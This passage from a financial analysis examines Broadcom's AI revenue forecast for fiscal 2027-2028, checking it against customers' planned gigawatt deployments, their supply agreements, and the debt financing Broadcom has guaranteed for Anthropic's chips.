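Tan did not show how he arrived at $30, but a rough calculation gives a similar figure. If AI revenue reaches $230 billion, and software and the older chips stay near their present level and bring in about $50 billion combined, total revenue would be $280 billion. An operating margin of 65 percent, one point below the fourth-quarter guidance, would give $182 billion of operating profit. Subtracting about $2.4 billion for interest, net of other income, and then tax at 16 percent leaves $151 billion, or about $30.50 per share with 4.94 billion shares.

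The same method gives earnings of only about $18 per share for fiscal 2027. Fiscal 2026 earnings should be about $11.60 per share if the fourth quarter meets guidance.

The target is consistent with the revenue forecast but leaves little room for lower margins. Each point of operating margin adds about 48 cents to earnings per share, so a margin much below 64 percent would put earnings under $30 per share. If new AI sales earn a 60 percent gross margin, operating margin in 2028 would be about 62 or 63 percent, depending on how much research spending grows, and earnings would be between $29 and $30 per share.

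A revenue shortfall would matter more. At that gross margin, every $10 billion of missing AI revenue would reduce earnings by about $1 per share.

Broadcom could make up some of the difference by buying back shares. The 4.94 billion share count is its estimate for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026 and excludes any repurchases. If free cash flow stayed near 46 percent of revenue, Broadcom would have well over $100 billion to spend in 2028. Retiring 3 percent of its shares would add about 90 cents to earnings per share.

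The target is presumably also a non-GAAP figure, like the other earnings executives discuss on these calls. If so, it excludes stock-based compensation, which currently costs about $1.60 per share a year before tax.

### How accurate earlier forecasts were

Broadcom's AI revenue has slightly exceeded its guidance in each of the last four reported quarters.

| Fiscal quarter | Guidance, $ billion | Result, $ billion | Difference |
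|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 6.2 | 6.5 | +5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 8.2 | 8.4 | +2% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 10.7 | 10.8 | +1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.0 | 16.7 | +4% |

The first guidance figure comes from VectorShift's summary of the September 2025 call. Guidance was even closer to the result for the second quarter of fiscal 2025. Fortune (2025) reported guidance of $4.4 billion for that quarter, and the growth rate that Broadcom gave a year later implies a result of almost exactly that amount.

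If the fourth quarter of 2026 follows the pattern, Broadcom will report between $21.9 billion and $22.8 billion of AI revenue on December 9. A result in that range would be of little help in predicting 2028 revenue. Broadcom issues quarterly guidance after the quarter has begun, when many of the chips are already in production, but some of the data centers its customers need for 2028 do not exist yet.

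Broadcom's annual forecasts are a better comparison, and they have been far too low. During fiscal 2024, the company raised its AI revenue forecast from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, according to Quartr's *Broadcom (AVGO) Goldman Sachs Communacopia + Technology Conference 2024 summary* (2026). Actual AI revenue was about $12 billion.

Tan's initial forecast for fiscal 2026 was too low by a larger margin. CEO Insights Asia (2025) reported that he at first expected AI revenue to grow by 50 to 60 percent, the same rate he was then predicting for 2025. That rate would have raised AI revenue from the $20 billion Broadcom eventually earned in 2025 to between $30 billion and $32 billion. Channel Insider's *VMware 9.0 and AI Push Broadcom to Record Highs* reported that some analysts expected more than $40 billion by September 2025. Broadcom now expects $58 billion, nearly twice what Tan's original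 growth rate implied.

This record supports Tan's claim that he is careful with forecasts, but it covers only a period when demand kept rising faster than anyone at Broadcom expected. Tan abandoned his first view of 2026 after a new customer placed large, immediate orders. The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 already include the plans of that customer and the other five, so unexpected orders are less likely to make up for a shortfall. These forecasts also depend more on other companies finishing buildings and power connections on time, and Broadcom has not yet had to meet an AI forecast during a major construction delay.

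## Whether the planned data centers add up to the forecast

Tan also told analysts how much computing capacity Broadcom's customers plan to install, giving most of the figures in gigawatts. Multiplying those gigawatts by Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt provides a rough check on the revenue forecast. At the price per gigawatt Tan gave, the plans would bring Broadcom between $600 billion and $900 billion, compared with the $345 billion forecast for fiscal 2027 and 2028 combined.

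### The planned deployments

The figures below come from StatementDog's transcript of the September call. Each one is new capacity, added to whatever the customer already has.

| Gigawatts | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| OpenAI | none given | 1.3 | more than 5 | more than 6.3 |
| Meta | not split by year | not split by year | not split by year | 3 |
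| Google | none given | none given | none given | none given |
| Two unnamed customers | none given | none given | none given | none given |

Anthropic's first gigawatt uses Ironwood, and the 5 gigawatts for 2027 use its successor, the TPU 8i. Blayne Curtis of Jefferies asked whether the 10 gigawatts for 2028 included Google's purchases, and Tan said that figure was "just for Anthropic".

All of OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 are for Jalapeño chips. The much larger figure for 2028 covers both Jalapeño and its successor, and Tan did not say how much of each. The successor was still "approaching tape-out" in September, so part of the 2028 plan depends on an unfinished design. OpenAI and Broadcom plan to reach 10 gigawatts in total by 2029, according to MarketBeat's transcript of the June call. Tan's schedule would leave less than 4 gigawatts for 2029.

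The schedule for Meta's 3 gigawatts runs through the end of 2028. In June, Tan said deliveries for the first gigawatt would start in the second half of 2027, so most of the total will probably be delivered in 2028.

Tan gave only a dollar figure for Google, "multi-tens of billions" a year for TPUs over the next several years. He said OpenAI would be the second-largest XPU customer in 2028, behind Anthropic, which puts Google third.

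### Rasgon's sum

During the call, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein added up the plans and got about 10 gigawatts for 2027, including 6 for Anthropic and OpenAI together, and about 20 for 2028, including 15 for those two. He must have estimated some of the rest, because the plans Tan quantified for the two years total a little over 24 gigawatts, which leaves nearly 6 for Google and the two unnamed customers. Tan accepted the total, on the condition that customers get their sites ready.

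Rasgon then divided Broadcom's revenue forecast by the gigawatts and got $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. He contrasted this with the roughly $40 billion suggested by a competitor. Tan treated the lower number as support for his claim that XPUs cost less than half as much as GPUs.

At the end of the same call, Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho asked how revenue per gigawatt would change with later generations of chips. Tan said the value of what Broadcom supplies was $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, and he expected it to stay in that range. He gave the range twice in his answer, so he probably didn't misspeak.

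The table shows what Rasgon's gigawatts would be worth at each price.

| Revenue, $ billion | Gigawatts | At $11.5 billion each | At $20 billion each | At $30 billion each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2027 | 5 | 58 | 100 | 150 |
| OpenAI, 2027 | 1.3 | 15 | 26 | 39 |
| All customers, 2027 | 10 | 115 | 200 | 300 |
| Anthropic, 2028 | 10 | 115 | 200 | 300 |
| OpenAI, 2028 | 5 | 58 | 100 | 150 |
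| All customers, 2028 | 20 | 230 | 400 | 600 |

At $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, $345 billion pays for between 11.5 and 17 gigawatts rather than 30. Anthropic's 5 gigawatts alone would bring in $100 billion to $150 billion in 2027, leaving at most $15 billion of the $115 billion forecast for Google, OpenAI, Meta, the two unnamed companies and every AI networking chip that Broadcom sells to anyone else.

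Price differences between customers can't reconcile the planned data centers with the $115 billion forecast. If Anthropic paid only $20 billion per gigawatt, the other 5 gigawatts planned for 2027 would have to bring in about $3 billion each.

### The same gap in March and June

Analysts had noticed the problem six months earlier. MarketBeat's *Why Broadcom's $100B AI Revenue Forecast May Be Conservative* (2026) reports that on the March call Rasgon counted 3 gigawatts for Anthropic in 2027, 1 for OpenAI, at least 2 for Meta and at least 3 for Google. Tan agreed that the total was getting close to 10. Rasgon had assumed about $20 billion of Broadcom content per gigawatt, and Tan replied that the amount varied by customer, "sometimes quite dramatically", but was "not far from" that figure. Ten gigawatts would therefore be worth about $200 billion, while Broadcom was forecasting more than $100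 billion.

Other analysts were using similar prices per gigawatt. Vivek Arya of Bank of America put Anthropic's 1 gigawatt in 2026 at $20 billion. Curtis estimated that revenue per gigawatt would rise from $13 billion in 2025 to about $18 billion in 2026 and $20 billion to $25 billion in 2027, according to GMT8 Press. He concluded that AI revenue in 2027 could exceed $200 billion.

Arya estimates that Anthropic accounts for $20 billion of the $58 billion in AI revenue that Broadcom expects for fiscal 2026, which leaves $38 billion from other customers. Anthropic's plans grow fivefold in 2027, which would bring its spending to $100 billion at the same price. For Broadcom's AI revenue to total $115 billion, sales to all other customers would have to fall to $15 billion, even as OpenAI and Meta increase their orders.

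On the June call, Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen recalled Tan's earlier range as $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt and pointed out that 10 gigawatts would then bring in far more than $100 billion. Tan answered that content per gigawatt would increase with each generation of chips, though he had told Ben Reitzes of Melius earlier on the call that it was "relatively stable". Tan did not explain in either answer why the forecast was so low.

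Until September, Broadcom could say that its forecast of "more than $100 billion" was a minimum, and therefore compatible with $200 billion. Tan's more precise figure of "approximately $115 billion" rules that out, which makes the conflict harder to explain.

The mix of customers behind the 10 gigawatts has also changed. Rasgon's March count put Anthropic's share for 2027 at 3 gigawatts. Rallies' *Broadcom to Supply 3.5GW Google TPU Compute for Anthropic Starting 2027* reports 3.5 gigawatts, from an April filing. By June the share was 5 gigawatts, but the total for all customers was still 10. Meta probably accounts for some of the difference, because its first gigawatt was now due to start arriving only in the second half of the year.

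Tan's wording about Anthropic also changed. In June he spoke of 5 gigawatts "beginning in 2027", which could mean deliveries spread over several years. In September he said he expected Anthropic to deploy all 5 gigawatts in 2027. If the June wording is accurate, much of that capacity will come after 2027.

### Late data centers

Tan's own explanation to Rasgon was that some sites will not be ready. He said Broadcom had judged "conservatively" that "somewhat less" than 30 gigawatts would go into production, and that the $350 billion did not require all 30 to be running by then.

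Tan told a Goldman Sachs conference on September 8 that customers had to start construction immediately to have sites ready in 2028. Much would then depend on permits and the pace of building, he said (Asuncion, 2026, *Broadcom Stock Has Gone Nowhere in 2026 Despite Doubling AI Revenue*).

Late sites are a real risk, but to explain the whole gap at Tan's prices, 13 to 18.5 of the 30 gigawatts (43 to 62 percent) would have to slip beyond October 2028. A reduction that large is hard to describe as "somewhat less". Delays from 2027 to 2028 would not explain the gap, because 2028 already has more gigawatts than the forecast allows for.

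The explanation is weakest for 2027. Sites due to open that year should already have been under construction in September 2026, when Broadcom was checking customers' land and power before accepting their requests. It would be odd for Tan to tell investors that he expected 5 gigawatts from Anthropic if he thought half of its sites would miss the year. In June he also said Broadcom was "planning to ship 10 GW in 2027", referring to its own deliveries rather than to when customers would switch the chips on.

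### Accounting years and delivery dates

Tan may have given some of the gigawatt figures by calendar year. In March, The Next Platform, a trade publication quoted by SemiWiki, presumed he meant fiscal years, and in September he told Rasgon "we're talking about fiscal years". But he said this while discussing when sites would be ready, and customers generally plan by calendar year.

Counting deployments by Broadcom's fiscal years instead of calendar years lowers the two-year total by only about a tenth, assuming deployments of 10 gigawatts in calendar 2027 and 20 in calendar 2028, with the pace rising smoothly throughout. Broadcom's two fiscal years run from November 2026 to October 2028. They exclude the last two months of 2028, when about 4.4 gigawatts would be deployed, and include the last two months of 2026, when about 1.1 would be. The total falls from 30 gigawatts to just under 27,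 and revenue per gigawatt rises from $11.5 billion to about $13 billion.

Even that small improvement disappears if Broadcom delivers the chips two months before customers start using them. If the gap is six months and growth continues at the same pace, Broadcom would have to ship chips for nearly 38 gigawatts over the two fiscal years, and revenue per gigawatt would drop to about $9 billion. The delay therefore makes the conflict worse, unless Tan's gigawatts already refer to shipments.

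### A cautious forecast

Tan says he tries to be conservative, and his first forecast for fiscal 2026 was little more than half of what Broadcom now expects. If he has been equally cautious about 2027, AI revenue could reach $200 billion, enough for 10 gigawatts at the low end of his price range.

Broadcom's current sales make $200 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2027 unlikely. The company expects AI revenue to grow 30 percent in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026, to $21.7 billion. For fiscal 2027 to total $200 billion, that revenue would then have to grow by about 36 percent every quarter, reaching $75 billion in the last one.

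Broadcom would also need far more components than it had ordered when Tan repeated the 10-gigawatt plan in June. If new AI chips cost about 40 percent of their price to make, the $55.2 billion of purchases it had committed to for fiscal 2027 would support about $138 billion of sales. That would cover 10 gigawatts only if Broadcom's sales were below about $14 billion per gigawatt, and at $20 billion per gigawatt it would cover about 7.

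This is a rough test, because the commitments also cover other products and Broadcom has presumably ordered more since. But an extra $85 billion of sales in 2027 would need about $34 billion of additional production, much of it in wafers and memory that other chip companies also want. Tan's remark that Broadcom could ship "significantly more" is believable for an extra $20 billion or so, but there is no sign that Broadcom has arranged to ship nearly twice its forecast.

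### Chips, racks and power

The two prices may also measure different things. The $115 billion is revenue from AI semiconductors, while the higher price could be for complete racks.

Broadcom has sold racks before. The Next Platform's *Broadcom Goes Wide With AI Systems And Takes On The ODMs* describes Anthropic's 2025 order of more than $10 billion as one for "AI racks". Some of the analysts' $20 billion estimates from March may therefore have included equipment that Broadcom no longer plans to supply. If Tan's $20 billion to $30 billion also refers to complete racks, and Broadcom's chips make up about half of the value, its own content would be $10 billion to $15 billion. The forecast would then cover between 23 and 34.5 gigawatts, which would resolve the conflict.

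Tan's words count against this reading. He called the $20 billion to $30 billion "our content" and explained it by the price and power use of individual chips. The $35 billion financing for Anthropic's first gigawatt also fits a high figure better. If it pays for the computing equipment, $11.5 billion for Broadcom would be only a third of the total, and the accelerators, their memory and the network normally account for more than that. However, Broadcom has not itemized what the $35 billion buys.

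The gigawatts may also include power that never reaches a chip, since some of a data center's electricity goes to cooling and some is lost on the way to the racks. If customers count all the power a site uses, while Tan's price applies only to the computing equipment, Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt of site capacity will be lower. This would explain the whole gap only if at least 42 percent of the electricity went to something other than computing. Modern data centers use much less than that for cooling and other overhead, so this explains part of the gap at most.

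Accounting for networking, by contrast, lowers the estimate of revenue per gigawatt. Broadcom's AI revenue includes switches and optical parts for data centers that use Nvidia's processors, and these sales are unrelated to the 30 gigawatts. If they made up a tenth of the forecast, revenue from the planned XPU sites would be only about $10.4 billion per gigawatt.

### How much of the plan Broadcom needs

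None of these explanations is enough by itself, but several together could be. If Tan's gigawatts are for calendar years and Broadcom ships the chips shortly before customers switch them on, the total falls to about 27 gigawatts. If a fifth of those slip beyond fiscal 2028, the remaining 21 would be worth about $430 billion at $20 billion per gigawatt, the lowest price in Tan's range. A forecast set 20 percent below that, to be safe, would be about $342 billion.

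The result is almost exactly Tan's number, but only because each assumption was chosen to reduce the total. At $25 billion per gigawatt, with the same delays, the forecast would be about 35 percent too low. Morningstar's *Broadcom* avoids the problem by using a wider range, estimating that 20 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI would bring in $200 billion to $400 billion over two years, or $10 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt. The lower half of that range leaves room in the forecast for Google and the other customers, but at the top of the range, revenue from Anthropic and OpenAI alone would exceed the forecast.

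The risk to investors depends heavily on which price is right. At $11.5 billion per gigawatt, Broadcom needs customers to take chips for all 30 gigawatts on time to meet its forecast, and each gigawatt delayed past October 2028 lowers two-year revenue by $11.5 billion. At $20 billion per gigawatt, it needs only 17 gigawatts, so it could still meet the forecast if customers postponed more than 40 percent of their plans.

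The forecast seems to leave some room for delays, since Tan has repeatedly agreed with prices near $20 billion per gigawatt and said the forecast does not depend on all 30 gigawatts. But Broadcom's component orders and current sales fit the dollar forecast much better than they fit 10 gigawatts at $20 billion each, so the gigawatt figures look more like what customers hope to install than what Broadcom has arranged to supply. Analysts who multiply 10 gigawatts by $20 billion to predict $200 billion of revenue in 2027 are relying on the less certain of Tan's two sets of numbers.

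Broadcom has not disclosed how much revenue it received for Anthropic's first gigawatt, which it is delivering in 2026. That figure would settle much of this question.

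## What the customers have agreed to buy

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have signed supply agreements with Broadcom, but the companies have kept most prices and minimum quantities secret. The commitments that outsiders can value add up to less than a third of the $115 billion Broadcom forecasts for fiscal 2027.

| Customer | Date of agreement | Quantity | Period | Part known to be firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
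| Google | April 2026 | not disclosed | up to 2031, at least for networking | a "very substantial" sum |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | 3.5 gigawatts, or 5 according to Tan | from 2027 | not disclosed |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 10 gigawatts | by 2029 | 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 |
| Meta | April 2026 | 3 gigawatts | through 2028 | an order for 1 gigawatt |

### Google

Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026) of April 6, a notice American companies file when something important happens between quarterly reports, describes two agreements with Google. Under the first, Broadcom will develop and supply future generations of the TPU. Under the second, a Supply Assurance Agreement, it will supply networking and other parts for Google's next AI racks "through up to 2031".

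The 2031 date seems to apply only to the second agreement. Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* apply it to the TPUs as well. They may be right, but Broadcom's wording leaves the length of the TPU agreement unclear.

The companies did not disclose the financial terms. In June, Blayne Curtis of Jefferies asked Tan whether Google had committed to a fixed amount or to a share of its purchases. Tan called it "a very substantial dollar amount", according to MarketBeat's transcript.

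If that means a fixed minimum, it protects Broadcom when Google needs fewer TPUs than planned, but it doesn't entitle Broadcom to any orders above the minimum. For example, if Google promised to spend $25 billion a year and then needed $60 billion of TPUs, it could give the other $35 billion of work to MediaTek without breaking its promise.

Tan's September figure of "multi-tens of billions" of dollars a year is the amount Broadcom plans to deliver. He did not say that Google has to buy that much.

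### Anthropic

Broadcom disclosed in the same notice that Anthropic would get access to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity "through Broadcom", starting in 2027. Anthropic (2026) announced the deal that day, giving the amount only as "multiple gigawatts" and calling the deal its most significant compute commitment so far.

Broadcom also disclosed that how much of the capacity Anthropic uses is "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". The notice does not define success or give a figure for what Anthropic would owe if it used less.

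For now, the condition looks easy to meet. Anthropic said in April that its annualized revenue was more than $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts the company's spending on computing at about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 percent of revenue a year later.

In June, Tan said the April agreement was for another 5 gigawatts, not 3.5. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* also gives 5 gigawatts, but for Anthropic's deal with Google and Broadcom together. The two numbers would be consistent if 3.5 gigawatts came through Broadcom and 1.5 through Google's cloud business. Another possibility is that Anthropic increased its order between April and June. Tan has not explained the difference, which matters for determining Broadcom's largest customer.

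Anthropic's earlier orders totaled $21 billion by December 2025, according to VectorShift, with $10 billion in the first order and $11 billion in a second for delivery in late 2026. If those orders cover the roughly one gigawatt that Anthropic is installing in 2026, Broadcom receives about $21 billion per gigawatt. That is within the $20 billion to $30 billion range Tan gave in September and well above the $11.5 billion implied by his forecast. But the first order was for complete racks, so some of the money pays for other companies' components.

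More of Anthropic's contracts became public on October 26, 2026, when it filed for an IPO. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that, according to an amended version of the filing, Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver.

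The $121.3 billion is probably the strongest public evidence of demand for TPUs, since Google supplies Anthropic mainly with its own chips. But it is a poor guide to Broadcom's sales, because Anthropic pays Google for machines that are already running, and the price includes buildings, electricity and Google's profit. Google can also get some of the chips through MediaTek.

Anthropic also has a direct contract with Broadcom, under which one of its subsidiaries leases chips for a quarterly fee (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Under an agreement that took effect on March 31, 2026, Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of those fees with notes, which are promises to pay later. The $42 billion is a credit limit, so it does not show how much the chips are worth. Anthropic blacked out the price per pod (a large group of connected chips), which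 would have helped outsiders estimate how many pods the lease covers.

Anthropic's chip leases seem to last about five years. Some of its power contracts last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). By June 30, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. It rents buildings and power as well as chips, from many suppliers, so only part of that total can go to Broadcom.

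Leasing also affects when Broadcom records revenue. Under American accounting rules, a lease that covers most of a machine's useful life generally counts as a sale on delivery. With a shorter lease, the owner spreads the income over the term. A five-year lease covers a large part of an AI chip's life, so Broadcom can probably record most of the revenue at the start. If it had to spread the income evenly, $20 billion of leased chips would add only $4 billion a year to its AI revenue.

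### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI and Broadcom agreed in October 2025 to deploy 10 gigawatts by 2029. In June, Tan said "we have a contractual commitment" to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of that in 2027. He has not described the other 8.7 gigawatts as contractual, and in September he said only that he had "line of sight" to the more than 5 gigawatts planned for 2028.

Even the 1.3-gigawatt commitment may be less firm than it sounds. Tan did not say whether OpenAI must pay for chips it decides not to take, or what it would owe if its data centers were late.

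Meta and Broadcom announced a 3-gigawatt partnership in April 2026. By June, Broadcom had received an order for the first gigawatt, including accelerators and networking. The order is better evidence of future sales than the announcement, although Broadcom warns in its annual report that customers can delay or cancel orders.

Deliveries don't start until the second half of 2027, so much of the revenue may fall in fiscal 2028. The MTIA chips Broadcom planned to ship between August and October 2026 presumably belong to earlier, smaller orders. Tan has given a plan for the remaining 2 gigawatts but has not mentioned an order.

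At $11.5 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts and Meta's first gigawatt would be worth about $26 billion. The two unnamed customers had placed orders for another $6 billion by June. The combined $32 billion would be only 28 percent of the fiscal 2027 forecast, even if Broadcom delivered all of it that year.

Google and Anthropic have probably committed to much more than the other four, so the true share is likely far higher. Broadcom could resolve this by publishing the minimum amounts they have to pay, but it has little reason to, because the figures would help competitors and its other customers could use them to decide what prices to ask for.

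### Whether Anthropic is overtaking Google

Tan said in September that Anthropic was "on track to become our largest XPU customer in 2027," according to StatementDog's transcript. He forecast that Anthropic would stay first in 2028, with OpenAI second.

Broadcom did not break down that quarter's revenue by customer. It delivered Ironwood chips "in high volume" to both Google and Anthropic, and began production shipments of the newer TPU 8i to Google. Tan's use of the word "become" suggests Google was still the largest customer.

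The two may already be close. If XPUs make up about 70 percent of AI revenue in fiscal 2026, they will bring in around $40 billion. Vivek Arya of Bank of America estimated that Anthropic accounts for $20 billion of the year's AI revenue. If all of that came from XPUs, Google, OpenAI, Meta and the others would account for only $20 billion combined, and Anthropic would almost certainly be ahead already. Either Arya's estimate is too high or part of the $20 billion comes from networking and other equipment.

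Tan's ranking is consistent with his revenue forecast. At $11.5 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic would spend $58 billion in 2027. After OpenAI's planned purchases, at most $42 billion would remain for Google, even if Meta and the unnamed customers bought nothing. In 2028, Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans would leave no more than about $57 billion for all other customers combined, slightly less than OpenAI alone would spend.

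All of this depends on who counts as the customer. Anthropic uses TPUs designed by Google and can obtain them in several ways. When it leases the chips from Broadcom, Anthropic is clearly the customer. When Google buys the chips and rents them out through its cloud business, Google pays Broadcom, although Anthropic does the computing. An investment vehicle can also buy the chips for Anthropic to use, in which case Broadcom may bill neither company.

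Published accounts differ even on the chips for 2026. Tom's Hardware attributes Anthropic's first gigawatt to the agreement Anthropic made with Google Cloud in October 2025, but Tan said in June that Broadcom itself was providing access to that capacity. Broadcom has since helped arrange $35 billion of outside financing for it.

Broadcom's largest customer in 2027 could be either Anthropic or Google, depending on whether the customer is the company that uses the chips or the one that pays Broadcom for them. In March, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein counted at least 3 gigawatts for Google in 2027. If that is still right, and 1.5 of Anthropic's 5 gigawatts come through Google's cloud, Anthropic is first by use, with 5 gigawatts to Google's 3, but Google is first by payment, with 4.5 gigawatts to Anthropic's 3.5.

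Tan assigns all 5 gigawatts to Anthropic, so he seems to count by user. That makes sense for describing where demand comes from, but an investor worried about unpaid bills would want a ranking by buyer, since Google is much better able to pay than Anthropic.

Anthropic and Broadcom deal with each other directly. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 business relationships. Anthropic and the partner named each other in only four of these, including the one with Broadcom. Google's relationship with Anthropic was not one of the four, although its cloud contract is one of the largest.

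### Why Google isn't taking more

On the September call, Arya pointed out that Google keeps saying it is short of computing capacity and asked Tan, "So why aren't they taking more?" He also asked how much say Anthropic and OpenAI have over their chips when they depend on other companies for sites and money.

Tan answered the second question at length. He said Broadcom was helping to arrange financing for Anthropic and OpenAI, and that its other four customers were secure enough to pay without such help. He did not return to the question about Google.

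He had partly answered this in June, when he accepted that Google would want more than one source of TPUs. Google may therefore be buying many more chips, but not all of them from Broadcom. This would explain how its demand could grow quickly while its share of Broadcom's sales falls.

Google could also be short of powered buildings or system memory, in which case extra TPUs would sit unused. Tan described such shortages later in the same call but did not connect them with Google. Some outside reports suggest instead that Google has cut its orders, which would be worse for Broadcom.

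Part of the answer may again lie in how Tan counts the chips. Google can't use the TPUs it rents to Anthropic for its own products or offer them to another cloud customer. If Tan counts those TPUs as Anthropic's, Google will look like a smaller buyer than it is.

I find no reason in Tan's remarks to think that Google is leaving Broadcom. He expects sales to Google to grow in 2028, and the April agreements cover future generations of chips. But Arya's question was fair, and an analyst who expects Google to provide much of the growth has little evidence for that.

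### How much depends on one customer

Broadcom sells to far more companies than the six that buy XPUs, but its revenue was already concentrated before the latest growth. Its five largest end customers accounted for 40 percent of revenue in fiscal 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report on Form 10-K*. That was roughly $26 billion, in a year when AI chips brought in $20 billion.

American companies have to disclose when a single customer provides 10 percent or more of their revenue, but they don't have to name it. Under this rule, Broadcom's customer is whoever buys from it directly, which may be a distributor. The end-customer figure counts sales by final buyer instead, so it gives a better idea of whose decisions matter. Broadcom should update that figure in its annual report for fiscal 2026.

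In fiscal 2027, Anthropic alone could provide nearly as large a share as those five companies did together. It will account for 35 percent of Broadcom's total revenue if it spends $58 billion and software and older chips bring in about $50 billion. In fiscal 2028, its share would be about 41 percent and OpenAI's 21 percent. These estimates are probably a little high, because some AI revenue comes from switches for data centers that use no XPUs.

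The table shows how the forecast would change if one of the two labs took fewer chips or took them later, and nobody else bought the chips instead. The calculations use $11.5 billion per gigawatt.

| AI revenue, $ billion | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's forecast | 115 | 230 |
| OpenAI takes nothing | 100 | 173 |
| Anthropic takes half of what it plans | 86 | 173 |
| Anthropic takes everything six months late | 86 | 201 |

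Losing OpenAI would reduce Broadcom's fiscal 2027 AI revenue fairly little. A six-month delay with Anthropic would reduce it much more, to about the total Broadcom would reach if quarterly AI revenue stayed at the $21.7 billion expected for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026.

The delay would also hurt fiscal 2028. Broadcom would gain the 2.5 gigawatts postponed from 2027, but 5 of the 10 gigawatts planned for 2028 would move into 2029. Because the gigawatts planned for Anthropic double between the two years, Broadcom would not fully catch up within the forecast period.

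Losing $57 billion to $58 billion from either lab in fiscal 2028 would reduce Broadcom's earnings by nearly $6 per share, to about $24. Tan has promised more than $30. Broadcom could also have to pay out on guarantees for leased equipment. In October it took on another guarantee, for custom AI racks, with a maximum liability of about $43 billion, according to Equibles.

Broadcom has some protection if Anthropic wants fewer TPUs, because it could offer them to Google, which uses the same ones. Google might want them if it really is short of accelerators, but it would still need somewhere to install them and might ask for a lower price.

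OpenAI's Jalapeño and Meta's MTIA accelerators have no obvious second buyer, so if either company cancelled, Broadcom might be unable to sell the ones it had already made. If the cancellation came early enough, Broadcom could make other chips with the wafers and memory it had reserved.

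## Financing and the claim that OpenAI and Anthropic will become hyperscalers

Anthropic and OpenAI account for well over half of Broadcom's planned growth, and they are the two XPU customers that need outside financing. Broadcom has helped arrange $98 billion so far, all of it for Anthropic. It promised to cover up to about $72 billion of the lenders' losses to get them to agree.

### How the AI XPV platform works

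Broadcom (2026) announced the AI XPV platform on June 9 with Apollo and Blackstone, two investment firms that lend money on behalf of insurers and other clients. The platform is meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028 for leading AI labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The first deal raised $35 billion for more than 1 gigawatt at Anthropic.

Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, described the structure of that first deal. Together with Broadcom's filings, it gives the following sequence:

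1. An Apollo unit called Atlas SP Partners set up a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own this equipment.
2. The vehicle raised money from investors, almost all of it as debt.
3. It buys racks built around Broadcom's accelerators. It draws the money over several years, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026).
4. Anthropic leases the racks for five years and runs them at sites belonging to Fluidstack, a data center operator.
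5. The vehicle uses Anthropic's rent to repay the lenders.
6. If Anthropic stops paying and the racks sell for too little, Broadcom pays the senior lenders what they are still owed.

The debt came in three parts.

| Notes | Amount, $ billion | Interest rate | Broadcom guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 1 point above US government bonds | yes |
| A2 | 24 | 5.75% | yes |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | no |

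The A2 notes pay 2.75 percentage points less than the B notes, a saving of $660 million a year on $24 billion. Part of the gap is because the B lenders are repaid last. Most of the rest probably comes from Broadcom's guarantee, and Anthropic benefits because its rent has to cover the interest.

Broadcom has not disclosed when the vehicle pays it. Since the vehicle buys the racks outright, Broadcom should be paid around the time of delivery, while Anthropic pays over five years. Broadcom said in its quarterly report that an investor partner agreed to "take on" contracts to buy the racks and lease them to a customer. This suggests that Broadcom would otherwise have leased out the racks itself and waited years for much of the cash.

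### What Broadcom has guaranteed

On the September call, Jack Adair of Melius put Broadcom's maximum exposure on the first deal at about $29 billion, which matches the figure in the notes to Broadcom's accounts for the quarter to May 3. It is slightly less than the $30 billion of guaranteed debt, probably because Anthropic will start paying rent before the last racks arrive. The exposure grows as the vehicle installs racks and shrinks as Anthropic pays.

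If Anthropic made equal payments but stopped two years after all the racks were running, the senior lenders would still be owed about $18 billion. If the racks then sold for $10 billion, Broadcom would have to pay $8 billion, or about 60 percent of its net income in the August quarter. Broadcom could also take over the lease and look for another user, which would make sense if accelerators were still scarce.

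Adair asked whether Broadcom would typically guarantee $29 billion for each later gigawatt. Thuener said she had nothing to announce and could not give an overall maximum because Broadcom would judge financing "on a deal-by-deal basis" and tailor each deal to the lab and the investors.

By then, news of another deal had leaked. *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing* (Deutscher, 2026) and *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) had both reported talks in August. On October 26, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced $63 billion of financing for Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027.

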